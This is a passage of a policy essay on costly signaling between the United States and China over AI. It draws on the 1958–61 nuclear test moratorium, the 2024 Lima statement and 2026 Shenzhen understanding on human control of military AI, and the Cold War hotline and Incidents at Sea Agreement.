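James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) provided the standard account of what makes such messages believable. It distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, which means accepting a loss at the outset, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because their own voters would punish them. A lab that halts a training run sinks a cost, because it can't recover the lost time. A president who makes a public pledge ties their hands, because they suffer only if they break it. Tying hands conflicts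 directly with reversibility, since the pledge is believable only to the extent that going back on it would hurt.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies and agreements. A treaty that is easy to leave ties a government's hands only loosely, but a president who spends months winning Senate votes for it has sunk a cost that other governments can see.

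Suppose a sincere government would gain 6 if its rival believed it, while an exploiter would gain 4. Both would take a step that lost them 3, so the rival would learn nothing from seeing it. Neither would take a step that lost them 7. Only the sincere government would take a step that lost it between 4 and 6, which would give the rival a reason to believe it. If officials reduced the loss from 5 to 2 to make the step safer, they would also remove that reason.

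Such a range exists only if the sincere government gains more from being believed than the exploiter does. In the tables of the first section, a government that fears disaster gains 5 when both sides hold back instead of racing (3 rather than −2). One that does not fear it gains 4 when it races against a trusting rival instead of a racing one (5 rather than 1). The first government would therefore take a step that lowered its payoff by between 4 and 5, and the second would not. But if the payoff for racing alone rises from 5 to 9, the exploiter's gain rises to 8, and it would copy any step that a sincere government would find worth taking.

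Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, derived a similar condition for reassurance between states. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a dispute over how often that is possible. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, while their opponents think well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to send. Judging by the numbers above, the answer seems to depend on how large an advantage the winner of the AI race would gain. The opponents have a good case if the advantage is modest and temporary, but the realists have the better one if winning brings lasting dominance or leaders believe it does.

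*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States could halt its own AI development first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt, partly because halting first would be a clear signal that requires a sacrifice. This more dramatic proposal would easily pass the test of credibility, since a government that intended to win the race would hardly halt first. But the United States would be giving up its lead during the halt, and a lead of a few months leaves very little time to negotiate.

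Even so, a riskier step can be the better choice. Under the earlier decision rule, with B at 10, a safer step that risks 2 but has only a 10% chance of a response loses 0.8 on average, while a step that risks 7 and has a 50% chance gains 1.5. Whether this holds for real steps depends on how much credibility the extra risk adds, which nobody has measured for AI.

Some steps reduce the conflict because they burden an exploiter more than a sincere government. Data center inspections, for example, do more harm to a company hiding a training run than to one with nothing to hide, although an honest company also has trade secrets to protect. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair: installments, which a government pays over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at once but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds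 made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low. For AI, a reducible cost might be the money spent on a secure building where experts from both countries could examine models. That money is largely wasted unless an agreement follows, so a government that expects to cheat has less reason to spend it.

### Whether small steps can make up for it

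Defenders of graduated reciprocation can reply that small sacrifices add up. A government that gives up 0.5 at each of ten steps gives up 5 in total, which is within the range that separates a sincere government from an exploiter in the example.

This works only if the losses are permanent. A lab that makes up the time after each week-long pause has lost perhaps one week by its tenth pause, not ten. If the steps are fully recoverable, repeating them reveals little more. If they are not, the government loses the full 5 in the end, and the rival has no good reason to relax until the total has passed 4. Repetition does let the government stop early. If it gives up after four unanswered steps, it has lost 2, whereas it would have lost 5 with one large step. Osgood's advice to persist through a long silence would use up much of that advantage.

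Another version of the reply is that a government learns about its rival from each exchange. Suppose it starts with a 30% belief that the rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival matches an easy step 80% of the time and an exploiter 60%. By Bayes' rule, one match raises the belief to 36%, and five in a row raise it to 64%. If a step is so hard to match that exploiters do so only 20% of the time, while sincere rivals still do so 80% of the time, a single match raises the belief to 63%. So a government can learn about as much from five easy exchanges as from one hard one.

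Unfortunately, the calculation treats each answer as separate evidence, which is wrong if all five come from a patient cheat. Rewarding every answer makes this worse by giving the cheat a reason to keep playing along. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* finds a general tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building long-term trust. Answering every good move in kind may produce plenty of cooperation while leaving each side unsure why the other is cooperating.

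Small steps are a more reliable way to learn about one's own position. A short pause with monitoring shows how long labs take to restart (r in the decision rule), and a drill in which inspectors look for a planted violation shows how quickly they would find a real one (d). A government that cuts these times from twelve months to four can take a larger step next time, even if its opinion of the rival has not changed.

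### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States learned the harm a failed pause can do when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. President Dwight Eisenhower had announced in August 1958 that the United States would suspend its tests for a year from October 31 while the powers negotiated a ban. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the halt, and Soviet tests continued until November 3. After that, neither country tested for almost three years, even though they had no treaty or inspectors.

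On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), by a scientist who helped run the American tests, gives these figures. The Soviets had plainly been preparing for some time, and Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought it must have been at least a year. In the decision rule, d was close to zero for the explosions, which instruments detected at once, and very long for the preparations.

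The United States returned to different kinds of testing at very different speeds. In *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, Kennedy (1961) gave the order on September 5, and the first underground test took place in Nevada on September 15, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The first atmospheric test took place near Christmas Island in the Pacific on April 25, 1962 (*U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*), nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. High-altitude tests, which needed rockets, were the most difficult. In June 1962 the crew destroyed one warhead in flight after a radar lost track of the missile, and another missile exploded about a minute after launch. The test called Bluegill succeeded on its fourth attempt, on October 26.

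Ogle attributes much of the difference to what people had been doing during the pause. In Nevada, contractors had kept working on related projects, including a nuclear rocket engine and research on detecting underground explosions. About eight or ten sites there could already host a full-scale test, and the weapons laboratories had kept most of their experienced test staff under various headings. The government had disbanded the organisation that ran overseas tests and dismantled most of the Pacific site.

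The Nevada teams were less ready than the two weeks suggests. General Austin Betts of the Atomic Energy Commission told the laboratories that meeting the date of the first test mattered more than what they learned from it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that his senior staff unanimously thought this seemed insane. The teams were also short of holes and cable. At the end of August officials had still not authorised drilling new vertical holes because they feared the public would find out, and preparing to resume tests during a pause looks much like preparing to cheat.

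Lost capability explains only part of the eight months. Ogle describes Kennedy as delaying every step towards atmospheric testing. In early October 1961 one official thought aircraft could begin dropping test bombs within weeks, but the president did not authorise the series until the following March. Reopening a full Pacific test site, however, would have taken at least six months no matter how determined he was.

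The military loss seems to have been recoverable. In a televised address that March (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, although they had supplied data for two or three years of further work. He was arguing for new American tests and had reason to stress Soviet gains, which makes the concession more credible. Trust recovered less well, and Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. In January 1963 he repeated that he would not accept an indefinite one.

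He also rejected the idea of pausing again while keeping the laboratories on alert. He argued that top scientists would not concentrate on preparing an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stand by waiting for another country to break its word. Yet ten months later, in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he postponed underground tests during talks with the Soviet Union and said the country was keeping its ability to resume at any time. The two positions are more consistent than they look, because in 1963 he was postponing tests in an active programme during a round of talks, whereas his earlier warning was about waiting indefinitely.

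What happened after the 1963 treaty supports the warning. The government promised to stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and at first it kept that promise, with specially equipped aircraft and regular exercises. But as a return to such tests came to seem unlikely, the programme lost money and people to more urgent work, and by 1975 it had effectively ended. The four colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death conclude that a country can restart quickly only if it keeps essential people and equipment busy with closely related, useful work. They add that Nevada's readiness in 1961 owed more to luck than to planning. They were veterans of the test programme and opposed a permanent ban, and their claim that the country could not safely give up testing is hard to reconcile with the American moratorium in force since 1992. But their explanation of why Nevada was ready and the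 Pacific was not does not depend on that claim.

A paused AI lab would probably be more like the Nevada test site than the Pacific one, because it could restart quickly. It could keep running existing models for customers and move its researchers to safety work, which would keep its chips and most of its staff in use. But a government could hide a secret training run in a busy data center, and a rival that saw how quickly the lab could restart might doubt that it had given up much. The United States faced a version of this problem in August 1961, when it put off drilling for fear of being found out. A government that pauses AI development could partly avoid the problem by announcing at the start which teams and machines will keep working and letting the rival check what they are doing.

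## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, about two months before Biden left office. Their single-sentence statement is the clearest small step the United States and China have taken together on AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two governments had never said this together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

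On paper this is a restraint measure, but neither government had shown any sign of wanting to do what the sentence forbids.

### What each government published

Each government published its own account of the meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same statement except that the leaders "stressed" the need.

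The two readouts differ more in the surrounding text. The American readout adds that both leaders want to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that they stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout omits both points but keeps the milder ones about international cooperation and "AI for good for all". About three and a half hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued a second account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both points in nearly the American words. China therefore accepted the wider language but gave it a less prominent place, and a reader with only the first two documents might conclude that Beijing had accepted nothing on military AI beyond the nuclear principle.

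All three documents state the nuclear commitment in a passage about AI, but the commitment itself does not mention AI. The words "instead of AI" appear only in a short item from the state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). Taken literally, the official wording rules out any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons, even one built from simple electronics, while Xinhua's wording rules out only AI.

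### The route to Lima

The United States, Britain and France were the first to promise to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did so in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. The three governments had made their own commitment without waiting for a reply, which is close to what Osgood recommended.

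China suspended high-level military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to the research institute USIP. They also agreed to work on AI safety and risk.

That led to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* describes as the first formal talks on AI between the two countries. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. Press reports suggested the talks did not cover nuclear decisions. The same year, each government co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, though both concerned civilian uses.

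In September 2024 the effort seemed to have failed. At a conference on military AI in Seoul, the United States endorsed a declaration that included human control of nuclear weapons, and China did not. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed in two months, he replied only that the two sides now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside.

The wording may partly explain this. The Seoul declaration repeated the 2022 promise, which covers actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Chinese officials may also have preferred an agreement between the two presidents to a document that other governments had drafted. Both explanations are guesses, and Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing.

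### What the sentence covers

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures a government uses to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and to send the order to its forces. In the American system, satellites would detect the heat of enemy missiles at launch, and radars would track them later in flight. Officers would judge whether the attack was real and brief the president, who might have only a few minutes to choose among prepared options. The military would then confirm the president's identity and send a coded order to crews in submarines, missile silos and aircraft. China reveals less about its procedures but has to carry out the same basic tasks.

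| Stage | What AI could do | Effect of the Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Identify missile launches in satellite and radar data | None |
| **Decision support** | Estimate the size of an attack and draft possible replies | None |
| **Authorisation** | Order the use of nuclear weapons in a leader's place | Rules it out |
| **Launch** | Aim and fire the weapons | Rules out firing without a human decision, but leaves open how much a machine may do after one |

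The first two stages matter because a leader who acts on a false warning is still a human making the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, which was caused by sunlight on clouds. If he had believed the system and persuaded his superiors to retaliate, humans would have controlled the decision throughout, which would have satisfied the Lima principle.

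People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, who ran arms control policy at the State Department in 2020, gives two possible examples from conventional warfare. He cites press reports that Israeli officers under pressure in Gaza sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that suggested people to strike. He also cites a report that an operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Project Maven, an American targeting system, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether either system works badly. But a president who approved a computer's recommendation after 45 seconds would also satisfy the Lima sentence.

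Governments have good reason not to ban AI from decision support altogether. Ford argues that the right tools could give a president more control. At present, a president in a crisis has to choose from a small set of plans prepared in advance, with very little time to alter them, for example to spare a particular city. An AI tool might draft new options in those few minutes and estimate how many civilians each would kill. But nobody has records of a nuclear war on which to train or test such a tool, so a president would have little basis for knowing when to distrust it.

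### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated part of the process by deploying Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. As Ford understands it, Perimeter would fire the country's remaining nuclear weapons if its sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff. He believes Russia still operates it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described a less automatic system, which leaders would activate in a crisis. If contact then failed, he said, a small crew in a deep bunker would make the final decision.

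It is hard to tell whether Perimeter would comply with the Lima statement. If Yarynich is right, duty officers, not the country's leaders, decide after the attack. If the system is fully automatic, the human decision comes earlier, when leaders switch it on. Ford points out that a landmine works this way too, since the person who lays it sets the conditions for the explosion and then leaves. A government could call either arrangement human control, and the statement doesn't specify how close to the launch the decision has to be.

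Automating retaliation through Perimeter could make leaders less likely to launch by mistake. If they know that their forces will retaliate even if they are dead, they have less reason to fire on a warning that may be false. However, a fault in the system could be catastrophic.

The attraction is greatest for a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders and has relatively few weapons that would survive it. China, with a much smaller arsenal, fits that description better than the United States. If the Lima statement made either side give up a useful option, China probably gave up more.

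Russia was not a party to the statement. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks after a meeting in China, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A three-way forum would be the natural place to ask how Russia's Perimeter system works now.

### Was it too easy?

Ford's main criticism is that the two presidents took only "low-hanging fruit". He thinks control of nuclear weapons is the power leaders would be least willing to hand to a computer, so promising to keep it is easy. Sullivan largely conceded the point in Lima when he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI that control.

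Ford even describes a case in which a government might reasonably break the promise. Once an all-out nuclear war had begun, each side would try to destroy the other's remaining weapons before they could be fired. Because that task depends mostly on speed, Ford sees some logic in letting AI handle it without human approval. He accepts that this would hardly be consistent with the Lima statement, but doubts that anyone would care by then.

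He is more worried about AI in conventional war. For example, the United States and China could be fighting over Taiwan, with an American AI system choosing targets to disrupt China's conventional forces. It recommends a set of headquarters and communications links, and American officers approve the list, but some of the links also carry orders to China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders lose contact with some of their missiles and cannot tell whether a nuclear attack is starting, so they feel pressure to use the missiles before they lose them. This happens even though humans approved every strike and nobody let AI make a nuclear decision.

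Ford notes that all three of the largest nuclear powers have contemplated using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for this. China's 2004 guidance to its missile forces discussed making nuclear threats if a conventional war was going extremely badly, although China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first.

This danger exists without AI, because human planners can also misjudge what a target means to the enemy. They could program an AI system to avoid nuclear communications, but only if they knew which ones those were, and governments try to hide that. AI would add speed. A commander who reviews hundreds of strikes a day may not notice that together they are cutting a rival off from its nuclear forces. Ford presents his argument as a basis for further study, and it rests on reasoning rather than on an actual case.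 Still, he seems right that AI in conventional targeting is the more urgent problem, because AI is already helping to choose conventional targets and no one has reported AI anywhere near authorising a nuclear launch.

Sullivan defended starting with an easy agreement, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that the governments could build from basic principles. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in these fields. An easy agreement can also give officials wording to reuse later. A negotiator who wants to discuss warning systems can start from a principle that Xi has already endorsed and ask what it requires at the warning stage.

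That defence holds only if the governments take a second step. If they stop at the first, the public may think the governments have dealt with the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, when they have dealt only with the least likely one.

### Why nobody can check

The agreement has no means of verification, and adding one would be very difficult. Unlike a nuclear test, software in a command bunker gives no outward sign of what it does. Neither government would let foreign inspectors examine its launch procedures, since anyone who understood them well enough to check them might also learn how to disable them. An inspection would also be out of date after the next software update.

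Even with full access, an inspector could confirm that an officer has to turn a key, but not whether the officer would ever refuse when the computer recommended turning it. The two governments could at least tell each other, in general terms, which steps require a person and how they train that person to question a machine. Neither could verify the other's description, but the descriptions would be more informative than the Lima sentence. A government that gave a false one would also risk exposure by a defector or a spy.

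### The Shenzhen understanding of 2026

Two years later, a much broader version of the principle came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Bessent used the term SI, for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.

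Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The third may cover only the launch of an operation, which would allow every later strike to be automatic.

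The official Chinese summary does not confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The summary does not mention military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's own view, although it records a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they could equally refer to civilian AI. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear sentence within a day.

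The difference in vocabulary is probably not the obstacle. When a journalist asked about "super intelligence" in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American term (Xinhua, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson kept using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The first difficulty is the meaning of "major". An invasion is clearly major, but it is less clear whether the word covers a drone sinking a patrol boat or a cyberattack that shuts down a port for a day. A small action near Taiwan could have larger consequences than a big one elsewhere.

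"Involved" is just as vague. It might mean that an officer approves each strike, that an officer watches the system and can stop it, or that a general approved the operation the day before. Militaries already allow some automatic weapons for good reasons. Ford gives the example of a warship's gun system that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. Neither navy would keep to an understanding that banned such defences, but if "involved" included the captain who switched the gun on, it would permit almost any autonomous weapon.

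Even a strict version would not prevent the accident that worries Ford, in which officers approve every strike on a list without realizing that the strikes threaten China's nuclear forces.

### Whether it worked as a first step

The United States gave up almost nothing by making the Lima statement, since it repeated part of a promise from 2022. The statement did not delay any AI model or reveal any technology. In the decision rule from the previous section, the monthly loss and the permanent loss were both close to zero, so the step was worth taking even with a very small chance of a response. The United States could also reverse it easily, because there is no treaty to leave.

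A rival could exploit the statement by secretly automating its own launch decisions, but it would gain little. The United States did not want such a system anyway, and the rival would itself bear most of the risk of a malfunction. The more realistic danger is that an American official would take the statement as evidence of how China uses AI in its warning systems or in conventional war, although China promised nothing about either.

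Like other steps that require almost no concessions, the statement revealed little about either side's intentions. China's change of position between Seoul and Lima may be the most informative part. It suggests that China will accept some limits on military AI if the wording is narrow and the other party is an American president.

The diplomacy that followed is harder to credit to Lima. Sullivan said he "obviously" had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. By July 2026 China's Foreign Ministry was offering to implement the two heads of state's consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that in September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and an AI incident channel.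 They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But by then AI had become far more capable and a different president was in office, and either change could explain the new agreements without Lima.

The United States and China have a mixed record in larger groups. Both voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024. In February 2026, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, both declined to sign a declaration that 35 countries supported. The American refusal fits the Trump administration's preference for dealing directly with Beijing. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue on superintelligence must not "drift toward global governance".

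The 2022 promise, the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding look something like graduated reciprocation. Three Western governments bound themselves, China matched part of their promise two years later, and the principle then spread from nuclear weapons to major military operations. The last step is by far the weakest because it rests on Bessent's interview. Osgood would also have objected to the inconsistency of Washington's other signals that week. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, and Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" in the same interview.

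Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish the Shenzhen understanding there in one agreed text, which their governments failed to do in November. They could also extend the Lima sentence to the actions that inform a nuclear decision. The United States has promised human control of those actions since 2022, but China has not. The extension would cover warning and decision support, where AI is much more likely to play a part, and would not slow the development of any model.

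## The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the Lima sentence, the United States and China agreed on a principle but did not create a new way to reach each other when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up two such arrangements during the Cold War. The 1963 hotline let their leaders exchange written messages in an emergency. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave their navies rules for meeting safely and a yearly chance to raise complaints. Both of these confidence-building measures outlasted the Soviet Union.

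### Eleven hours in October 1962

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev that suggested a way out. Embassy staff had to translate it and send it to the State Department, which passed it to the White House. This took more than eleven hours in total, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The embassy's translation, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), is marked 7 p.m. and lists the letter's arrival as 4:43 p.m., so most of the delay seems to have come after the embassy began sending.

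The next day Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with a tougher demand, that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Broadcasting was faster, but it made Khrushchev's terms public, so it was harder for him to soften them.

Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis. According to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), nothing came of the idea because each had put it into a draft treaty on general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its programme. In December 1962 the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and the two sides reached an agreement six months later.

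### How the hotline worked

Diplomats signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on June 20, 1963, ten days after Kennedy's speech at American University. The memorandum has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. Each government had to keep its end of the link working at all times and deliver any message promptly to its leader, but neither had to reply.

The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave translators exact wording to work from and leaders time to think before answering. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters, four sets each way.

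The two sides encrypted their messages with one-time tape. The sender's machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched paper tape, and the receiver reversed the process with an identical tape. An eavesdropper cannot recover the message if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other's embassy in its own capital.

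According to the Crypto Museum, a Norwegian company built the cipher machines because both sides could regard it as neutral. Its neutrality was doubtful, since Norway belonged to NATO and, as Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM* explains, the company had developed the machine for the Norwegian forces and the alliance. But using this machine meant that neither power had to show the other its own secret cipher equipment. The hotline is therefore a good example of cooperation that revealed very little secret information, because the two governments chose a technology that gave neither of them an advantage.

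Testing of the hotline began in August 1963. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not in the White House as many people believe, according to EUCOM, the US military command in Europe. The first American test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Operators kept exchanging test messages day and night so they would know at once if the line failed.

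The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours and both powers had fleets in the Mediterranean. On June 8 Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his message with what its own sailors saw.

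Leaders used the line again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. The official history concludes that it has "proved its worth", although that is the judgement of a government that built it. Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have misread the aircraft in 1967 without a message, but the line cost so little that preventing a single misunderstanding between nuclear powers would have justified it many times over.

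The two governments improved the link as technology changed. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* kept each old circuit running until the new ones worked and both sides agreed to drop it. The *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984) added fax machines, which could send maps and charts as well as text. The link later moved to email, according to We Are The Mighty.

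### Rules for meeting at sea

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following and harassing each other. Captains steered across each other's paths to force a change of course, crews aimed guns at passing ships, and pilots flew low over decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew past an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the sea shortly afterward, killing the bomber's crew. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* also mentions trouble involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971.

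The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The talks needed only two nine-day sessions, which Smith credits to the naval staffs who ran them and kept the subject out of politics. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

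Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, summarises the main duties on manoeuvre. Ships must stay well clear of each other and follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. They must not hinder the other side's formations or carry out manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes, and surveillance ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision.

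The agreement also bans behaviour that sailors could mistake for the start of an attack. Ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, fire anything towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Crews use standard flags, lights and sounds to show what they intend, and each side warns other shipping three to five days before an exercise that could endanger it. A 1973 protocol extended the protection against simulated attacks to civilian ships.

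After an incident, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Delegations also met every year to review the past year's incidents. A captain who broke the rules could therefore expect the complaint to reach his own admirals, who could discipline him. The agreement renewed automatically every three years, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

### Whether the rules worked

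The best-known evidence that the 1972 agreement worked is the judgement of John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, who said in 1985 that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because captains decide which incidents to report, and a new complaint procedure changes what they report.

Other causes could also explain the fall. The agreement came out of the same summit that limited long-range nuclear missiles, so relations were improving anyway. American ships left the waters off Vietnam soon afterwards. The Soviet navy was also growing into a global fleet, with more valuable ships to protect. And governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, when a return to ordinary years would follow even without a treaty.

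The timing of Lehman's remark counts against some of these explanations. By 1985, relations were much worse than in 1972. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Lehman was building a larger fleet to fight the Soviet one. He had no obvious reason to praise an agreement with Moscow. The rules probably helped, though nobody can measure how much.

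The rules did not settle disputes over where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The United States was asserting its right of passage there, and the 1972 agreement covered only the high seas. The rules have not always restrained pilots either. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Even so, a Russian deputy foreign minister said in 2017 that there was room to refresh the agreement.

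Other countries copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. American and Russian delegations celebrated the agreement's fortieth anniversary together at the Naval Observatory in Washington. The Naval Historical Foundation (2022) expected no joint celebration of the fiftieth, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

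### Features that made both possible

The hotline and the naval agreement had much in common, though they differed in what counted as normal use.

| Feature | Hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Emergencies, with no list of events that qualify | Conduct of ships and aircraft on and over the high seas |
| **People in charge** | Trained operators, who pass messages to leaders | Naval officers |
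| **Routine use** | Constant tests, with real messages kept for emergencies | Daily encounters and a yearly review |
| **Limits on forces** | None | None |
| **Leaving** | No procedure in the memorandum | Six months' notice |

Neither agreement limited forces, which made both acceptable to each side's military but also meant that they did nothing to slow the arms race. The Soviet navy kept expanding after 1972, and the American navy expanded in the 1980s. The White House (1963) announced the hotline as a "limited but practical step forward", a description that fits both agreements.

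### The American and Chinese record

The United States and China have copied most of these arrangements, with much weaker results. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed an agreement on regular talks about military safety at sea, but it contained no rules for ships like those in the 1972 agreement. Rules followed in 2014, in a non-binding memorandum. In 2008 the two ministries agreed to set up a secure telephone link.

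The first serious test came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get anyone with authority to take his calls.

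The telephone link did not prevent a similar silence in 2023. On February 4, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow avoids part of this problem because it carries text, which arrives even if nobody on the other side is willing to answer a telephone call. Chinese officers may also be unwilling to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes longest in the cases that matter most. A written message would at least give those leaders something to consider while they decided.

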